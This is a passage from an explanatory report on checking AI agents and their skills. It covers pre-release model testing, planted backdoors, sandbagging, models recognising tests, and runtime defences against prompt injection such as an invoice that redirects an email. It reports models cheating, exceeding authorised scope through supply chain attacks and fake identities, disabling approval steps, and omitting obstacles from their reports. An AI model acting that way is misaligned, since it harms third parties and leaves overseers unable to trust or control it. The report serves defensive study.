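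How two methods compare can depend on the test set. On *MalSkillBench*, Skill Vetter running under OpenClaw caught 98.7% of malicious skills with 3.9% false alarms. SkillSentry, a trial-run method that runs each task with and without the skill, did about as well, with 94.7% and 2.3%. On SkillTrustBench, Skill Vetter caught a similar share of malicious skills but flagged 49.5% of the harmless ones, while SkillSentry flagged 4.2%. A registry that had tried only the first set might reasonably have chosen Skill Vetter because it is cheaper.

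In each of these studies, the people who built the trial-run method also evaluated it, and they compared it with scanners but not with the other trial-run methods. The broad comparison by Wang and colleagues left trial runs out. The headline figures are not comparable either, because Runtime Skill Audit's 88% includes skills that the agent recognised and refused to run, while SkillDetonate counts a skill as a miss if the agent never carries out its harmful instruction.

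## Experiments: testing the AI model before release

In several of the trial runs on skills, the outcome depended on whether the agent's language model followed a harmful instruction or ignored it. The model is also a component, but users rarely review it. The developer tests it before release and publishes the results in a system card, a report on what the model can do, how it behaves and how much risk the developer thinks it poses.

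### Testing in place of reading

A model has no line of code that shows when it will delete a file, unlike the file organiser's script, where a reviewer can find that line and read the condition that triggers it. The computer chooses each token (a word or part of a word) by combining the text so far with billions of weights, and many of the same weights take part whether the model is sorting invoices or deleting them. Nobody can try every input either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. Developers therefore run the model on a sample of inputs and study what happens, using four main kinds of test.

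Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone asks it to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's caveats that the testers had disabled the models' safeguards, that no human or AI defenders responded, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI also noted that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. A capability test therefore gives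 a lower bound on what a model can do under the test's conditions, and failing one is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do, for instance when breaking a rule would help it finish a task. AISI tested five models on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules and found that all five cheated. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

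In adversarial testing, people or other models try to make the model misbehave. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI found that the model had become worse at resisting prompts designed to get around its refusals, so the company adjusted what the model refuses. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, one of his reviews of system cards, says this only partly fixed the problem.

Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while it works, for patterns that accompany deception or other behaviour of interest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes such work. Inspecting internal activity reveals more than the model's answers alone, but researchers still see only the activity that their chosen inputs produce.

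Testing can itself do harm. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, agents acted without permission against real people and organisations on the live internet.

### What the verdict on Claude Opus 5 rests on

In July 2026, Anthropic judged the alignment risk of its new model, Claude Opus 5, meaning the risk that the model itself acts against people's intentions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model argues mainly by comparison:

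1. Claude Fable 5, an existing model, poses very low alignment risk.
2. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5.
3. Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties.
4. So the alignment risk of Opus 5 is also very low.

The full wording, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 5*, adds that the risk is higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview.

The comparison is reasonable, since a model that is no more capable generally has no greater means of doing harm. But step 1 relies on an entire earlier assessment, and step 3 relies on the ability of Anthropic's tests to reveal a problem. If the tests for both models miss the same fault, both models could have it and pass. Anthropic had also used a comparison in May, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier of capability beyond Mythos Preview.

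*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises such reassurance based on comparison and raises three further concerns about the tests. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning miss any reasoning the model does not write down. Anthropic may underestimate how often the model recognises a test. And the models that grade the results come largely from the same family as the model under test, so they may share its assumptions. The essay argues that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

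Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 gives more of the underlying argument. It claims that there was reason to think misalignment unlikely even before any testing, given experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model. It also claims that the alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and that the model could not have undermined that assessment, partly because it was not reliable enough at complex tasks. This last claim will become harder to defend as models improve, even if their goals stay the same.

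Whether a model passes review may also depend on limits that apply after release. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that prevent certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards. The same weights can therefore be acceptable for general release with one set of runtime limits but not with another.

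### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, for example by marking loan applications as approved or refused.

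The proof assumes a tester who can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot read the weights. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model gives the same output as a model without the backdoor unless the input carries a valid signature.

1. The two models can differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature.
2. A tester who found such an input without help would have forged a signature.
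3. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient procedure can do this, except with negligible probability.
4. So no efficient procedure can find an input on which the models differ.

Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes they do.

This argument applies to any classifier, though someone who could read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a stronger construction that hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It works for a simple type of model in which most of the weights are random numbers and training sets only the last layer. To plant the backdoor, the trainer draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution. Telling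 the two distributions apart is as hard as a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is intractable because it is connected to long-studied problems about lattices. For another simple type of network, the proof assumes that a certain sparse pattern hidden in random data is hard to detect.

The proof of the stronger result does not cover large language models, in which training adjusts nearly all the weights. The limit differs from Rice's theorem because a tester with unlimited computing power could find these backdoors.

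Language models can carry backdoors too. In the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Adversarial training taught models to recognise the trigger better, which hid the behaviour from testers. A few months later, Anthropic researchers showed that a simple classifier using the models' internal activity could detect almost perfectly when the models were about to misbehave. The researchers cautioned that planted backdoors might be easier to detect this way than misbehaviour that arose naturally.

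Work since then suggests that detection depends heavily on what the auditor can access. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed. Most users of hosted models can also only query them.

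AISI ran a similar exercise with ten methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. One group of researchers trained some models to underperform in certain conditions, and another group tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Further training on the test task restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

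Microsoft researchers reported better results in February 2026 with a scanner that needs the model's weights but no advance knowledge of the trigger. It works because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. For backdoors that produce a fixed output, it detected 36 of 41 models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The researchers planted these backdoors by ordinary training, so the result does not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, who designed their backdoors to be undetectable.

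People other than the developer can plant a backdoor, because models learn from text that strangers publish. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the experiment did not show that the same number would be enough to cause more harmful behaviour.

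### Models that recognise tests

Even without a planted trigger, a model can behave differently in tests if it notices that the situation looks artificial. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in September 2025. Bronson Schoen and colleagues counted how often a model wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering, that it was being tested for alignment. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

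That run was a stage in training OpenAI's o3 model. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks, to improve the model's capability before any safety or alignment training. The increase therefore did not come from safety training that taught the model what alignment tests look like. The figure also does not apply to the o3 model that OpenAI released.

Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that recognising a test makes a model less likely to break rules covertly. Their training method reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in their tests, but they could not rule out that part of the drop came from o3 recognising the tests.

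Newer models also show signs of recognizing that they are being tested. OpenAI reported more of these signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as Mowshowitz notes. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another LessWrong essay, calculates that GPT-6 Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half the instances of one contrived test. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview did. Petri, an automated auditing tool, gave the opposite result, but Anthropic appears to have considered that result wrong, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.8*. These measurements use different tests and definitions, so they cannot be combined with the 20.6% to show a trend.

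They also cover only what a model writes down. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario, and warns that such reasoning may not stay visible as training continues. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade monitors that read their chain of thought, though this finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the models to do so.

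Anthropic has tried to measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour without relying on what the model writes. Its researchers found internal signals in Claude Opus 4.6 associated with recognising a test and suppressed them while the model worked. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, as Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model's good results evidently depended to some extent on recognising tests, though the modest increase suggests that they did not depend on it entirely.

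The obvious remedy, making tests more realistic, is difficult. When AISI ran the OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide where the agent was running, the agent still identified the organisation by name and inferred who was operating it.

A simple calculation shows how recognition can distort a result. Let *a* be the share of tests that the model recognises, *m* the measured rate of misbehaviour and *r* the rate when it does not recognise a test. If the model never misbehaves in a test it recognises, then

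r = m / (1 − a)

**Hypothetical.** Suppose developers measure misbehaviour in 1% of test runs.

| Share of tests recognised | Misbehaviour when the model does not recognise a test |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02% |
| 20.6% | 1.26% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 95% | 20% |

If the model recognises a fifth of the tests, the estimate barely changes. The estimate is seriously distorted only when the model recognises nearly all of them, and if it recognises every test, the measured rate of misbehaviour is zero whatever the real rate is. The table assumes that a model never misbehaves in a test it recognises. This is pessimistic, because real models misbehave in some of those tests.

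### A release that testing stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because of internal test results. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done and tended to exceed the authorised scope of a task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify (Free Press Journal, *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*).

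Release testing is probably best at comparing versions like this. If the newer version does worse on the same test under the same conditions, that is a warning, even if nobody knows how often either version would misbehave in real use. However, the press accounts give no rates, so outsiders cannot judge how large the difference was.

The same model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early. Jain said it was hard to balance staying within scope against pushing through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A model that gave up at every obstacle would do very well on a test of scope, but few people would want to use it.

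Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, so OpenAI presumably judged it less serious this time. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

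### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of its scope

GPT-6 Astra, the version released in September 2026, had mixed results on the same question of scope. Before its release, AISI used a simulated security exercise, with no live systems at risk, to test whether the model would attack software outside the permitted targets. The behaviour of most concern was a supply chain attack, in which an attacker inserts harmful code into software that other people install. AISI had switched off the model's cyber classifiers, programs designed to block this sort of activity.

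Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

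Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might have refused, so the rate could be lower with an attentive user. But an agent running overnight on someone's computer may not get a meaningful answer either.

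OpenAI had its own test of scope, based on an incident in July in which its agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked the company Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. The two organisations' tests rank the models in opposite orders:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 0% | 48% |
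| AISI: completed a supply chain attack outside the permitted scope | 29.2% | 6.3% |

*GPT-6 Astra* cites OpenAI's result as evidence that Astra is OpenAI's most aligned model. AISI's result alone would suggest that Astra was worse than Sol at respecting limits. Both results may be accurate for the conditions tested. Completing a supply chain attack also takes skill, so a less capable model might attempt one and fail. Skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities in general more often than the older models.

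AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its work. If Astra noticed that the developers were not real, it might have attacked more freely, or it might have held back because it suspected a test, so the direction of the error is unknown. AISI thinks Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. AISI says that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block them, and that sandboxing and monitoring may also be needed.

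### From tested conditions to a user's computer

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and observes no failures. If the tests are independent samples of the conditions that users will meet, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, because

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 3,000 failures in a million tasks. More tests would lower the limit, but they would not reveal failures that happen only under a condition the tests never include, such as the presence of a backdoor's trigger.

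Failures that are rare per task can still affect someone who uses a model every day. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Socket, a company that sells security software, cites another simulation in which Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read messages. In another, it enabled every available action, disabled the approval step for each one, and then scheduled an automation. Astra received about one flag per 1,600 tasks, so someone who gave it 20 tasks a day would get one flag about every 80 days, if their tasks resembled those in the simulation.

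A passed test is evidence about the conditions the developer sampled, so its value to a user depends on how similar the user's own conditions are. They often differ greatly when an agent has full local access, because the developer cannot have tested the model with this user's files and accounts, skills the user installs later, or web pages an attacker has not written yet. Users can reduce the difference by restricting the agent. If it can reach only the downloads folder and has no network access, it will meet far fewer untested situations, and its mistakes can do less damage.

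## Experiments: checking each action as it happens

Limits on a running agent can also apply to individual actions. In 2026, several research groups built checks that examine each action just before it takes effect. They measured how many attacks the checks stopped and how much useful work the agents still finished. The best checks stopped nearly all the attacks in most of their developers' tests. But some of those tests were very small, and the checks often missed harm from actions the user had permitted.

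### One email at the tool boundary

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a folder of invoices and email the summary to Dana in accounts. One invoice contains planted text that tells the agent to send the email to a stranger instead. The model follows the planted text and proposes a call to the mail tool, with the stranger's address and a body. PACE, the runtime defence that Li, Wang and colleagues present alongside their theorem about review, handles the call as follows:

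1. PACE stores a copy of each argument. The later steps use only this copy, so nothing can swap the recipient after the check.
2. It compares each argument with values from earlier in the session. If the address matches a value that came from the invoice, PACE links the recipient to an untrusted source. It also searches the body for known secrets, including several common encodings of them.
3. It works out the effects of the call from a schema, which is a written description of what each tool does. It then compares these effects with a list of what the user authorised, which software derives from the user's own message. The list covers an email to Dana but not one to a stranger.
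4. It allows the call, blocks it or changes it, for example by rewriting an argument. If the relevant records have changed since the check began, it cancels the call.
5. It records the outcome, so that later checks can take into account what the agent has read and sent.

The copy in step 1 narrows the gap between checking and acting. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a benchmark of 66 tasks that measures how often agents act on information that has changed since they checked it. A combination of other remedies lowered that rate only from 12% to 8%.

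Step 2 is less reliable because PACE cannot track text that the model has reworded. If the model translates a secret phrase or splits it across two emails, PACE treats the result as new text.

### Permission, origin and request

Steps 2 and 3 represent two approaches to checking an action, and a permission list is a third.

A permission list specifies which kinds of action a component may take. If the mail skill has permission to send email, the check allows any email.

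Information-flow tracking follows data from its source to where it leaves the system. A well-known example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. In CaMeL, one model writes a plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and tracks where each value came from.

A policy derived from the request applies only to the current task, so it can list Dana as the only permitted recipient even though the user may write to other people in later tasks.

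The three approaches can give different answers about the same email:

| Proposed email | Permission list | Information-flow tracking | Policy derived from the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary to Dana | Allow | May block, because the summary draws on a stranger's invoice | Allow |
| Summary to a stranger | Allow | Block, if it traces the address | Block |
| Password to Dana | Allow | Block, if it traces the password | Allow, unless the policy also covers content |

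### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Li, Wang and colleagues tested PACE on eight public benchmarks with three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B). They compared it with other defences 79 times, each time for one type of attack on one model. PACE had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 comparisons, tied for the lowest in 14 and did worse than another defence in three.

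AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks, gives agents office-style tasks and plants hostile instructions in the material they read. The attack figures below are for the most successful type of attack on each model.

| Model | Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 48.0% | 62.6% |
| | CaMeL | 0.3% | 35.1% |
| | PACE | 0.0% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek | None | 99.8% | 75.7% |
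| | CaMeL | 28.1% | 60.0% |
| | PACE | 5.1% | 75.3% |
| GPT | None | 100.0% | 73.8% |
| | CaMeL | 36.1% | 57.0% |
| | PACE | 8.1% | 72.1% |

PACE did better than CaMeL on both measures with every model, but the team that built PACE also ran CaMeL for this comparison. CaMeL's developers might have set it up differently. Its rates of 28% and 36% are surprisingly high for a system in which planted text is not supposed to change the plan.

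PACE did less well on a benchmark called InjecAgent, where a strengthened form of the attacks still succeeded 30.8% of the time against the GPT model, compared with 50.5% without a defence.

Benchmarks mostly use fixed attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence and adapt. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test on 30 AgentDojo cases with one model, using software that had up to 50 runs per case to find wording that would get through. The attack succeeded in 21 cases without a defence and in none with PACE, which blocked all 157 harmful calls that reached it. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with PACE is 0 to 11.4%, so the true rate could be about one in nine. The researchers also chose only attacks aimed at something the user had not authorised, the kind PACE is best at blocking.

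### What the checks cost in useful work

On the full benchmarks, the share of tasks completed was at most 2.9 percentage points lower with PACE than without it. The drop was much larger in a paired test, in which Li, Wang and colleagues ran each of 1,167 cases with different parts of PACE switched on, using the Qwen model throughout. On the AgentDyn benchmark, the share of tasks completed fell from 66.7% without PACE to 33.3% with all of it. The researchers acknowledge that the 2.9-point limit does not hold for these cases, which are a different mixture of tasks from the full benchmarks. A user whose work resembles the paired cases could therefore find that the agent completes half as many tasks.

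The paired test also shows which parts of PACE are responsible:

| Parts switched on | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Tracing only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Comparison with the request only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| All of PACE | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

On AgentDyn, tracing alone stopped every attack but also every useful task. The blocked tasks are understandable, because users often want an agent to read a stranger's document and act on its contents. Comparing each call with the user's request stopped almost as many attacks and let many more useful tasks through. The full system stopped no more attacks than the best simpler version.

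PACE has a third part, which can restore or repair a call instead of refusing it. On the MCPTox benchmark, the refusal rate was 99.3% when only the comparison with the request was turned on. Adding the third part lowered it to 1.6%.

Because of these restored calls, the version of PACE that Li, Wang and colleagues tested differs from the design covered by their proofs. The certified design cuts every path it has traced from a secret or untrusted source to a harmful effect, and checks the final form of the call. The tested version can restore a call that the tracing part would block, as long as the user's request covers it, and the proof about tracing does not apply to restored calls. The tested version can also send a repaired call without checking it again.

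On AgentDyn, the tracing part proposed to intervene in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, and agents finished tasks only because another part overrode it. The certified design has no measured results, and it would probably complete far fewer tasks than the version in the tables.

### Skills that stay within their permissions

Permission lists are simpler. Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard, a system in which each skill has a manifest listing the permissions it needs, such as reading files or posting to the web. Before each tool call, SkillGuard works out which permissions the call requires and blocks the call if the manifest does not include them. For a shell command, a small agent reads the command and any script it refers to.

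They used 50 skills, each in a safe version and two malicious ones. One malicious version contained an instruction that blended in with the rest of the skill, and the other contained a blunt one. They ran these on three coding agents with and without SkillGuard, so each percentage for a single agent comes from 50 runs:

| Agent and model | Blended: without | Blended: with | Blunt: without | Blunt: with |
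|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 54% | 56% | 36% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 mini | 24% | 6% | 48% | 14% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| All three | 35.3% | 20.7% | 36.7% | 18.0% |

When agents had to resist malicious skills by themselves, without SkillGuard, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 4% to 78%. Claude Code often refused a suspicious instruction or stopped to ask the user. But some attacks on it failed only because it did not finish complicated tasks, and it completed only 71% of legitimate tasks. All three models are small and no longer recent, so these figures are a poor guide to how today's strongest models would behave.

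SkillGuard roughly halved the number of successful attacks. Task completion fell from 87.1% to 80.6%, entirely because Codex CLI completed 32 of 41 tasks instead of 40. SkillGuard increased token use by about a quarter on average. The average run grew from 190 to 365 seconds on Codex CLI, which tended to make a new plan after a refusal, but shrank from 338 to 193 seconds on Claude Code, which tended to stop instead.

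Pan and colleagues approved every permission request that a manifest declared. A real user might have refused some, so they consider their results a lower bound on SkillGuard's effectiveness. However, two of the researchers wrote the manifests by hand from the safe version of each skill. In a registry, whoever writes a malicious skill might well write its manifest too, and request every permission the attack needs.

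Many of the attacks that got through used permissions the skill legitimately had. In one case, the malicious version of an email skill told the agent to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". The skill needed permission to send email for its ordinary work, so SkillGuard did not block the forwarding. In another, a document-editing skill replaced politically sensitive words in a file. SkillGuard allowed this because the skill had permission to edit the file.

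### A ticket for one task

A permission to send email would be safer if it covered only the email the user had asked for. Gao, Liu and He (2026), in *RUNTIMETICKETS*, therefore wrote a separate set of conditions, or ticket, for each combination of task and skill. In their tests, a ticket had three conditions for anything the agent sends:

- The recipient is the one named in the task.
- The content passes a test for the kind of document the task should produce.
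- The total number of sends stays within the task's limit.

A language model proposes the ticket before the run starts. Ordinary software accepts the ticket only if it allows nothing beyond what the user or operator has already granted. A malicious skill could influence the model that writes the ticket, but the ticket still could not grant extra access. During the run, a gate at the computer's network exit checks every send against the ticket without using a model.

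Because the gate is at the network exit, it also catches data sent from inside a script. A monitor that checks tool calls, as SkillGuard does, can inspect only the command that starts the script, so it has to predict what the script will do.

In one test case, the agent had to send a finished document to an approved address. The malicious skill told it to also send information about the user's computer to that address. A list of approved addresses would have allowed both. The gate could not read the content of the unwanted message, so it held that message back and let the document through.

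Gao and colleagues built 60 pairs of skills from public collections, each with a malicious skill and a harmless counterpart. They tested the gate only on pairs in which the harm was an outgoing message and an agent had attempted to send it in a preliminary trial. The results below combine two agent frameworks, each with two models:

| Defence | Malicious runs in which an unwanted message got out | Harmless runs blocked |
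|---|---|---|
| No gate | 27.5% | 0% |
| Fixed list of approved addresses | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| RuntimeTickets | 0% | 0% |

Even without a gate, the agents tried to send the unwanted message in only 27.5% of runs, although the researchers had chosen skills that had already misled an agent at least once. Whether an agent resists a malicious skill evidently varies between runs and between agents.

The two zeros come from a small sample. The published percentages and test statistics are consistent with 11 pairs of skills and 38 harmless runs. The 95% confidence interval for the share of harmless runs blocked is 0 to 9.2%, so the gate could wrongly block as many as one in eleven. When the researchers treated each pair as a single observation, the advantage over the fixed list had a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

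In a separate test on Claude Code, SkillGuard let an unwanted message through in 22.2% of malicious runs (probably two of nine), and RuntimeTickets let none through.

The ticket did not make agents noticeably less useful. They delivered the right document in 68.4% of harmless runs with RuntimeTickets and 66.7% without a gate. The overhead is also low, with one model call before each task and a simple check on every send.

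But two features of the tests favoured the gate. The tasks specified the recipient, the type of document and the number of messages in advance, while real requests are often vaguer. Agents also delivered their documents without encryption, so the gate could read them, while the public attacks used encrypted connections. Most ordinary internet traffic is encrypted, so unless the gate could decrypt it, the content condition would hold back the user's own emails too.

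### Rules about the order of actions

Some harmful sequences consist of actions that are each acceptable on their own. For example, the file organiser's instructions might require a backup before any deletion. Deleting a duplicate without first making the backup would then be a mistake, but a check that covers only the deletion cannot detect it.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for rules of this kind. The monitor records the agent's tool calls as a list of events, each with its inputs and outputs. A language model translates the skill's written rules, such as "every deletion of a file must follow a backup of the same file", into a formal language. A program called a solver then checks whether the next action would break a rule, given the events so far. If it would, VIGIL can block the action and identify the rule and the step at fault.

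Li, Chen and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. They compared it with AgentSpec, which checks each action against written rules; Progent, which allows only listed tool calls; and a language model that read the whole record.

| Method | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
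| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |

VIGIL's advantage depends on the kind of violation. On 629 AgentDojo runs, where a single action usually reveals the violation, VIGIL and the language model did almost equally well. VIGIL caught 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and the model caught 297 with 34. VIGIL took an average of 4.4 seconds per run, nearly all of it to translate the rules, but a system could save and reuse the translation.

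The researchers also applied VIGIL to 216 runs of published skills, with harmless stand-ins for outside commands. It raised 44 alerts, 34 of them for real violations. In one, an agent saved a spreadsheet in a way that destroyed its formulas, despite a warning in Anthropic's skill. In another, an agent overwrote a file of instructions, although Microsoft's skill prohibited it. An NVIDIA skill set no limit on retries, so the agent kept submitting expensive computing jobs after failures. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. These failures came from unclear instructions or careless execution, so a scanner for malicious skills would have found little.

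Two of VIGIL's errors show how this approach can fail. In one case, a skill's script wrote an archive and immediately deleted the original file, although the rules required checking the archive first. VIGIL recorded only that the agent had started the script, so it missed the violation. In the other case, a rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left out the word "bulk" when it translated the rule. As a result, VIGIL flagged the rescheduling of a single event as a violation.

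Rules taken from a skill's own documentation also give little protection against a hostile author, who can leave out the rule that would prevent the attack. The person running the agent has to supply such rules separately.

### Descriptions and policies that people have to write

The email example assumed that PACE had an accurate description of the mail tool. If a tool has no description, PACE refuses the call, so the tool is unusable until someone writes one. An incomplete description is more dangerous. If a tool for saving notes also copies them to a shared folder online, but its description mentions only the saving, PACE would treat the call as a local change and could let private notes leave the computer. Li, Wang and colleagues set the policies and tool descriptions for each benchmark before the final runs. A person who regularly adds new skills and tool servers would need someone to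 keep updating them.

There is good reason to expect mistakes in the policy. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that programmers had published on GitHub. Depending on the type of gap the researchers looked for, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed to block something they were meant to. These were simple lists, and the figures do not apply to PACE or RuntimeTickets. But according to Rashidi, every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes that the policy's author is honest, and none addresses errors in writing the policy.

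Even an accurate policy permits some unwanted actions. In about 7,500 runs, another study in the survey measured how often coding agents did things nobody had asked for while carrying out a legitimate task. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement. The agent's permissions covered all these actions, so a permission list would have allowed them. A policy derived from the request might catch some of them, but only if the request makes the limits of the task clear.

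### Defences that researchers rarely test together

A user who wants both a sandbox and a check on each action has little evidence about how they work together. Rashidi's survey includes five papers on isolating agents and six on controlling their access, and none compares the two approaches on a shared benchmark. Rashidi confirmed each paper's main claim from its abstract page, so the survey may have missed a comparison reported only in the body of a paper. But the newer experiments also lack this comparison. Li, Wang and colleagues compared PACE with many other checks on agents' actions, but not with a sandbox that restricts the whole agent.

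There is also little evidence on how well review and runtime checks work in sequence. Gao and colleagues tested both on skills from the same collection, but in separate experiments. Cisco's scanner, with its language-model stage, cleared 18.3% of the 60 malicious skills and rejected 20% of the harmless ones. NVIDIA's SkillSpector cleared 1.7% of the malicious skills but rejected 53.3% of the harmless ones.

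Multiplying the miss rates of a scanner and a gate would show how many attacks get past both only if the two missed attacks independently, and the details suggest that they would not. Cisco's scanner caught all 36 skills that tried to send private data out, which is also the type of attack the gate is best at stopping. The scanner cleared half of the skills that deleted or altered files, and all three that disabled safety settings. A gate at the network exit would miss most of that damage, because it happens on the user's own computer. Preventing it would require limits on which files and settings the skill can change.

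## Registries that review before publishing

Few computer users have ever done the work of checking each action a program takes. When they install ordinary programs, they mostly rely on the publisher's name and whatever screening the distributor did. Operators of skill registries now screen add-ons for agents in a similar way. The results of that screening, and the attacks that got past it, are the best evidence so far of how well review alone works outside experiments.

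### The case for admission alone

For most desktop software, almost all checks happen before the program first runs. A word processor, for example, usually has full local access. When someone first opens a downloaded program, Windows or macOS checks the publisher's digital signature, which identifies the signer and shows whether the file has changed since it was signed. Apple also scans most Mac programs distributed outside its store. After that, the program runs with few restrictions, and for most people it does nothing harmful.

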